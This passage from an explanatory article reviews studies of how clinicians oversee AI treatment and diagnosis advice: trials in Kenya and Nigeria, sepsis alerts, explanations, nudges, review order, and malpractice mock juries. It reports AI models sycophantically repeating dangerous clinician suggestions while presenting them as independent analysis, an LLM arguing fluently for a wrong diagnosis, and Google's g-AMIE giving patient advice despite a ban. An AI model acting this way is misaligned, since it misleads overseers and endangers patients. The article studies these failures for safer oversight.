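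One such story can't show how often patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran from April to July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each reported event.

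Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Without adjustment, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were about 1.08 times as high in the AI group. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means lower odds of failure with the AI.

The likeliest explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

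| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A: failures | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B: failures | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics but worse in the combined figures, because most of the AI patients went to the clinic with more failures. The trial's adjusted ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, which supports this explanation.

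The 95% confidence interval around the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large relative reduction in the odds of failure, no effect or a slight increase. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more. NPR reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, although the AI group did slightly worse in the raw percentages.

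Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one, which could still be worth having. The LLM cost four cents per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8 in computing, plus the cost of building and maintaining the system.

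The officers' notes improved. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used the tool (odds ratio 1.71). Narrower measures of treatment did not show an improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which included receiving no antibiotics when none were needed. Among adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group and 24% in the other group started treatment. These groups were small, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

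### What the officers did with serious alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases.

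If the panel approved of every officer who followed the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the 805 who followed it partly or not at all. In the panel's view, the officers' main failing was under-reliance, or leaving good advice unused, whereas clinicians in many of the planted-error experiments had accepted too much bad advice. Even a perfectly alert reviewer could have protected patients from at most 42 bad recommendations in 1,000, while the officers had far more opportunities to lose a benefit by ignoring good ones.

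The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, however. The 28.4% is an estimate of how often the officers' choices looked right on paper, and an officer might have had a good reason that wasn't recorded, such as the patient being unable to pay for a test. Safe advice also isn't always useful. Njeri told NPR that the AI's recommendations are seldom wrong but that she finds about half of them helpful. Her team may see five or six patients an hour.

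### An earlier study at the same clinics

The tool had looked more successful a few months earlier, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. For visits after an introductory month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

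These results are compatible with the later trial's, because both studies found better notes and neither found a clear difference in how patients did. In Korom and colleagues' follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

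The number of errors helps explain why better notes might not make a visible difference to patients. Based on Korom and colleagues' figures, the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But only about 4% of the patients who answered the call felt no better, so most of these errors didn't cause harm that a patient would notice within eight days. The raters counted advice and follow-up instructions as part of treatment, and many common infections get better whatever the plan is. Other mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, may cause harm years later, after both studies had stopped following the patients.

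Two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical guidance for Penda.

Korom and colleagues could also see how much the tool's usefulness depended on clinicians acting on its advice, because it ran invisibly for those who weren't allowed to use it. At first, clinicians in both groups left a serious concern unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, so the visible alerts seemed to be changing little. Penda then coached the clinicians in the AI group and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. Treatment errors were reduced by only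 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 13% afterwards.

### Judging the same patients from notes and in person

Physicians who rate notes can't examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study around this problem at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The reviewers of the AI's advice were again not physicians. They were 21 community health workers with a three-year diploma, who saw 660 patients in five steps:

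1. A health worker talked to the patient, examined them and drafted a plan.
2. An LLM commented on the draft.
3. The health worker revised the plan or kept it.
4. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
5. That physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one had used the AI.

For a selected group of 59 patients, physicians from a university and teaching hospital also rated the two plans, using only the written records. They and the on-site physicians disagreed about whether the AI had helped:

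| For the same 59 patients | Academic physicians, from the notes | On-site physicians, who had seen the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error in the original plan | 63% | 93% |
| Found an error in the revised plan | 48% | 90% |
| Thought the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Thought the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement, but the on-site physicians saw little or none, and the small differences in their column could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues picked these patients partly because the on-site physicians had considered the original plan especially harmful, so the 93% isn't typical. But in the main sample of about 450 patients, the on-site physicians still found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

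Most of the disagreement seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians valued this more highly than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. The on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else, didn't regard blood pressure as a priority, or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The ratings can't show whether the AI corrected a serious omission or prompted some extra treatment that didn't suit the patient.

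Laboratory tests gave a measure that depended less on either group's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, then checked whether each plan would have treated the right people. After the AI's advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests. Only two of these 42 tests were positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Overall, the share of treatment decisions that didn't match the test results barely changed.

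The on-site physicians aren't a perfect standard, so a plan that moves closer to theirs isn't always better. About 11% of the patients who could be assessed for anaemia had it, and these physicians didn't order a test for most of them. Still, their ratings and the laboratory results both suggest that the AI helped much less than the notes implied.

Studies that judge care only from notes deserve less weight. If an AI prompts a clinician to record more symptoms and explain the diagnosis, the note will look better to a rater, even if the patient gets the same tablets. The rater also can't penalise a plan for overlooking something that nobody wrote down. The Kenyan notes may therefore have improved more than the care did, or the plans may have improved but had an effect on patients too small or too slow to detect in two weeks.

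The clinician's own opinion is an even weaker guide. In 95% of visits, the Nigerian health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care.

### Did the health workers choose the right suggestions?

The Nigerian study also tested how well the health workers filtered the AI's advice. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The health workers followed 34% of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Random picks would have achieved about 53%, so the health workers' judgement added very little.

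Dividing the suggestions they followed by the number they received gives a more detailed picture:

| Subject of the suggestion | Followed, if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

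The health workers followed helpful suggestions somewhat more often than unhelpful ones for prescriptions and advice, but there was almost no difference for tests. This doesn't show in the overall figures because many of the helpful suggestions were about symptoms and examination, and the health workers ignored most suggestions about those. Some of these may have arrived after the patient had left the room. An LLM, GPT-5, sorted the suggestions and judged which ones the health workers had followed, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

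The filter worked worst for tests. The on-site physicians counted 8 useless tests per 100 patients in the original plans and 10 in the revised ones. A health worker who isn't sure whether a test is needed may order it because it seems harmless.

Better information would have helped only a little. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the physician's description of the symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Either the physician's notes also left out something important, or the AI interpreted the same facts differently.

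The study can't show how any of this would have affected patients, because no one received treatment based on a health worker's plan. The health workers knew this, and they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They might have filtered the advice more carefully if their decisions had affected patients' treatment, or if they usually treated such patients themselves.

### Sepsis alerts in hospital

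Several US hospitals have used a sepsis alert called TREWS, which estimates risk from the patient's record and notifies staff when the signs of sepsis are strong enough. A clinician then opens the alert and confirms or dismisses the suspicion. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), by Henry, Adams and colleagues, covers two years of use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

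Like any override rate, the 38% doesn't show how careful the clinicians were, because many of the patients may not have had sepsis. The system also failed to flag 18% of the patients who turned out to have it.

In a companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the others.

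A prompt response may well have saved some of these patients, since sepsis can worsen within hours. But nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have confirmed the alert sooner when the signs were obvious or the ward was quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway. All of these patients had an alert, so we can't tell from this comparison what would have happened without one.

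A randomised trial of a simpler system avoids that problem. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues switched on an alert in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, at different times and in random order. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower in relative terms while the alert was on.

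The trial is good evidence that a fixed threshold can save lives when staff respond to it, although the alert used a short rule rather than a machine-learning model. It doesn't show how much the staff's judgement contributed, because there was no comparison group in which every alert automatically led to treatment. The trial could detect a benefit partly because it had six times as many patients as the Kenyan one and death is much more common among hospital patients than among people who visit a clinic with a cough.

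## Which ways of arranging the review help?

Staff in the Saudi hospitals could receive an alert before they had made a decision, while the Kenyan clinical officers wrote a plan and then read the AI's comments on it. A hospital can often choose between arrangements like these and add explanations, warnings or an approval step. Researchers have tested several of these options, mostly on diagnosis and with written cases.

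### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help a reviewer decide when to believe the AI. If she can see that the AI recommended an anticoagulant for an irregular heartbeat her patient doesn't have, she can reject the plan. This works only if the explanation reveals the fault and she notices it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in the experiment on breathing failure described earlier. About half of the clinicians who saw AI predictions also saw explanations that highlighted what the model had picked out on the chest X-ray. Without AI, 73% of their judgements were correct, and the table shows how that changed:

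| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased model, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that clinicians could see a sign of the fault on the screen, where the highlighting showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

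Written explanations can be more persuasive than highlighting. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's opinion on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one part, 623 lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Their accuracy changed as follows:

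| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Plus a heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plus a written explanation from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The LLM wrote each explanation to fit a prediction another model had already made. When that model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the LLM argued fluently for melanoma, pointing out that one half of the mole didn't match the other.

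The other part of the study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 points without an explanation and by 17.7 points with a written one, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors.

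That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Participants in the eardrum study were right more often to begin with, and wrong advice did make them less accurate. A better-supported benefit is that physicians who read the written explanations judged more accurately whether they were right, which can help a doctor recognize when to ask a colleague.

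Radiologists in another experiment did better when the AI's diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 also diagnosed one more case correctly when asked to reason step by step (16 of the 20, compared with 15), which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step answers were also about 125 words longer, adding roughly half a minute of reading per case.

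Some of the remaining benefit may be real. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows where a model detected something, but a written argument contains claims that a radiologist can check against the scan. The lay people judging moles knew too little to check such claims.

Researchers have studied what clinicians think of AI explanations more than whether the explanations prevent harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 of them with positive results. Only six measured safety, with two positive results and two negative ones. Treatment studies can have the same limitation. In a sepsis study described in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians rated the AI's recommendations as more useful when they came with explanations, and found comparisons with alternative treatments especially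 persuasive, but these ratings don't show whether the clinicians chose better treatments.

### Links to sources

Many clinical chatbots attach references to their answers so that doctors can check the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the sources it finds. They gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, many of them about treatment. Each physician answered alone, read CORA's answer, marked whether each source supported it, and answered again.

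Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported its answer:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

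Checking the sources is usually sensible, but it can mislead reviewers when a wrong answer appears to have support. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't.

Only 48 decisions tested whether physicians resisted wrong advice, and the supportive sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who had already begun to doubt their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's answer, so the apparent support may not have caused all of the switching.

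A genuine, correctly quoted source can still mislead if its patients differ from the one being treated, as in the dialysis trial in the first section. The reviewer therefore has to check who was in the trial, which takes longer than glancing at the quotation.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can give the AI's overall error rate or flag that the AI may be wrong about a particular patient. General warnings are easy to give, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that they made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in an invented tissue-classification task. But a doctor who knows only that 10% of plans are wrong doesn't know which ones, so she may become as suspicious of the good plans as of the bad ones.

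Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier measured the effect of flawed ChatGPT advice on physicians in Pakistan, combined the two kinds of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to one of two groups. Everyone worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of them. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also received a nudge, a change to the display that steers attention without restricting anyone's choice. It had two parts:

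1. **An anchoring cue** gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that physicians would start with realistic expectations.
2. **A selective-attention cue** rated the recommendation for the case in hand, with a number and a traffic light. Three LLMs each gave a confidence rating, and the average set the colour. In the registered plan for the trial, red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that but short of 100%, and green that it was 100%.

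Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, it added about 15 points in the three with errors. In the team's first trial, errors in three of the six cases had lowered overall scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover roughly half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different ChatGPT models and different participants.

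The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because the physicians received both parts or neither. It may also overstate how well the traffic light would work in a clinic. Three LLMs can probably detect an error a researcher inserted, but they may share a mistake that arises naturally, especially as one of the three in the registered plan was ChatGPT-5.1 itself. All three could then give a misleading case a high rating.

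A traffic light takes a second to read and could save time by directing a doctor's attention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are wrong, and the light turns red for 40 of those and for 95 of the good plans. A doctor who closely studied only the red plans would study 135 instead of 1,000. But ten wrong plans would have a more reassuring colour, and she would be less likely to catch them than without the light. She could reduce that risk by also studying a random sample of the plans that aren't red.

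### Who judges first

A doctor who reads the AI's plan before thinking about the case may anchor on it, meaning her judgement stays close to the first answer she saw. An obvious remedy is to make her write down her own plan first.

Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's prediction before they made any diagnosis and others only afterwards. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Among the physicians, the estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

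According to the paper's abstract, however, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The main support for this in the results is a measure of deference, which counted participants as deferential if they gave no right answers on images that the AI got wrong. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI was shown first. But the study divided 153 physicians into eight groups of about 19, so this is a difference of three or four people. Physicians could also be counted as deferential because they lacked knowledge. Each saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, and a physician who is right 11.5% of the time would often miss all of them without any AI.

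Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, using a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate. In both orders, the system could also show a summary of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
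| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |

The differences in score and time between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored about 9 points higher when the AI went first. This doesn't contradict the worry about anchoring, because the AI scored 87% by itself and staying close to its answer was usually a good idea. The researchers planted no errors to test what happens when the AI is wrong.

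These results give a hospital little reason to impose one order everywhere. Showing the AI's answer first is likely to work better when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, as in the specialist cases in the Google study. It is riskier when the reviewer knows the field well or has just spoken to the patient.

### When the AI has read the doctor's answer

If the doctor goes first, she may paste her own plan into the chatbot and ask for a second opinion. The AI can then anchor on her plan. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The system had been instructed to work independently.

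Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in 21 versions of eight models. They gave each version 61 difficult published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning, and told it to do its own analysis. Sometimes the clinician was an expert whose list of diagnoses included the correct one, and other times the clinician left it out and recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose, some of them dangerous.

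Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis. Some of this gain came from copying, since the diagnosis was on the list they had read. Misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

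The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had judged could kill a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of such steps at least once in 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its highest reasoning setting.

A second opinion is valuable because two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. An AI that has read the doctor's plan loses much of that value, as an invented example shows. A doctor writes 100 plans, 20 of them wrong, and asks an AI about each:

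| | AI hasn't seen her plan | AI has seen her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her right plans | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Agrees with her wrong plans | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Share of agreed plans that are wrong | 3% | 14% |

The AI's agreement with a doctor's plan is good evidence that the plan is right if the AI worked without seeing it. If the AI has seen the plan, its agreement only lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 14%, although the doctor probably feels just as reassured. She can't spot the problem from the AI's written reasons either, because it presents the ideas it took from her as its own analysis.

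Choosing a model that is harder to sway creates a different problem, because it can also resist valid corrections. When Lopez and colleagues had a clinician argue for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one in 97% of cases. Versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so in only 6% to 7%, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they accepted the correction only about a quarter of the time.

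Some remedies take the doctor almost no time. Adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in her reasoning restored the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 had lost, without reducing the benefit of expert reasoning. Software can also run the same question through a model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32% to 5% on average, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

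For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before telling it the clinician's view. The doctor can write her plan in one window while the AI works on the case in another, then read its answer and compare the two. Some of Everett and colleagues' participants may have done something like this by accident when they broke the rules and pasted in the case without their own answers.

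### The AI drafts and a physician approves

Google has tested an arrangement in which the physician doesn't conduct the consultation at all. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system called g-AMIE that works in three steps:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text. A second AI checks each reply before it goes out and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient.
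2. The AI writes a note with the patient's account, the findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit either the note or the message. She then approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The patient should receive no advice until she has decided.

In a simulated trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts.

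| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

g-AMIE gave advice in one consultation in ten, despite the ban. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally work under such a rule.

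Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations came from an earlier study, and physicians usually talk to patients instead of typing, so the saving in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

The physicians' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits helped more often when a clinician had written the draft. The pattern was weaker for treatment plans, but independent physicians thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Most of their objections were about the editing.

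This fits the earlier finding that people tend to make an AI's work worse when the AI is better at the task. But some of the edits that seemed to make the notes worse may have been harmless. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, which could lower a rating without changing the patient's care. They also added instructions to send patients for more urgent care. One such correction could matter more than a dozen deleted sentences, and counting the helpful edits doesn't measure this difference.

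### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may become less able to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their hospitals had introduced AI to help find adenomas, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

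That is a large drop, but this was an observational study. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first in ways that the adjustments for age and sex didn't capture. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy as reassuring.

The colonoscopy result is only weak evidence about treatment review. Finding an adenoma depends on watching a moving image closely, and a doctor may search less carefully once software does it for her. Reviewing an anticoagulant plan depends more on knowing about doses and interactions, and on remembering to ask about ibuprofen. She can also look up a dose, which she can't do with an adenoma she failed to see.

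The skill most at risk in treatment review may be noticing what a plan leaves out. A doctor who regularly writes her own plans has to think of the alternatives, while one who only approves drafts may get out of the habit. That is a reason to have her draft first in some cases, even if it doesn't improve those plans. The g-AMIE arrangement gives her the least practice, because the AI does the interview and the first draft. A hospital could check for a decline by occasionally asking doctors to write plans without AI and comparing the results over the years.

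### Making room for the patient's wishes

These experiments, like the earlier studies of AI errors, scored decisions against answers fixed in advance, so they don't show which arrangement would lead a reviewer to ask what her patient wants. Some arrangements give her more opportunity to ask than others.

A confidence signal could make matters worse. If three LLMs agree that apixaban at 2.5 mg is correct for the 84-year-old woman's neighbour, the signal may turn green even though she would rather not take another pill, and the doctor could reasonably take that as permission to move on. An explanation of why the drug prevents strokes doesn't address her wishes either. A comparison with other treatments, which clinicians in the sepsis study found persuasive, is more promising because it gives the doctor a reason to ask her whether she would rather risk a stroke or a bleed.

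Deciding first helps only if the doctor considers the patient's wishes at that stage. A form could have her record what the patient most wants to avoid before it displays the AI's plan. She should then give that answer to the AI, which needs it, but keep her provisional plan to herself, because Lopez and colleagues' results are a reason to withhold the doctor's conclusions from a model.

The Google arrangement may bring both the best opportunity and the greatest risk. The AI has time to ask every patient what matters to her, and the physician can read the answer in the patient's own words. But the physician may never speak to the patient, and in this trial the physician approved 93% of the messages. If the AI doesn't ask the neighbour about pills, the transcript may give the physician no reason to question the plan. The designers could add the question to every interview and require the physician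 to open the patient's answer before approving the plan. Researchers could test this with actors too, giving them the same diagnosis but different wishes and counting how often the approved plans differ.

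## How do liability and regulation affect the choice to override?

Suppose a patient who wants to take few pills has a stroke after her doctor didn't prescribe the anticoagulant that an AI had recommended. Her family may sue, and their lawyer may find the recommendation in her record. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow the AI even when its advice doesn't suit the patient.

### How a malpractice claim works

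*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that US and German law have similar requirements for a malpractice claim. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach, because patients of careful doctors can also do badly. The court has to decide whether the doctor met the standard of care.

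Courts traditionally based the standard of care on custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. Some US jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, according to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In a US trial, each side hires medical experts and a lay jury chooses between their accounts. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

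An AI's advice isn't itself the standard of care, so a doctor can be held liable for following it or for overriding it. If the doctor prescribes the 84-year-old woman 5 mg of apixaban on the AI's recommendation and she bleeds, her lawyer can show the jury the drug label, which calls for 2.5 mg. If the AI had recommended 2.5 mg, the lawyer could also show the jury the advice that the doctor ignored.

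Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that doctors can put themselves in legal jeopardy by departing from standard care on an AI's advice. But he has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far. Researchers have turned to mock juries because there are so few real verdicts to study.

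### Mock juries and missed scans

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University reported the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one for missing bleeding in the brain of a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage and the other for missing lung cancer in a patient who died.

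Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each case. One left out AI. The other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether the participant learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, the university gives these results:

| What the participant read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
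| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and the participant learned how often it does so | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The exact figure in the last row is 72.9% (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

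A juror could reasonably take the AI's finding as evidence that the bleed was visible on the scan. But the AI's false alarm rate also matters. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, an AI that finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans will raise 67 flags, 49 of them false. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will therefore usually be right, but a jury will hear only about a case in which she was wrong.

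Radiologists who use such tools know about the false alarms. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression. Jurors, however, seem to assume that AI is rarely wrong. Bernstein suspects that people think of it as magic that gets everything right.

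Giving participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI clears that do contain a bleed. This is a little odd, because a less reliable AI's agreement should count for less in the radiologist's defence. The error rate may have reminded people that some misses are unavoidable. A hospital that wants to use this defence would need to know its tool's error rates.

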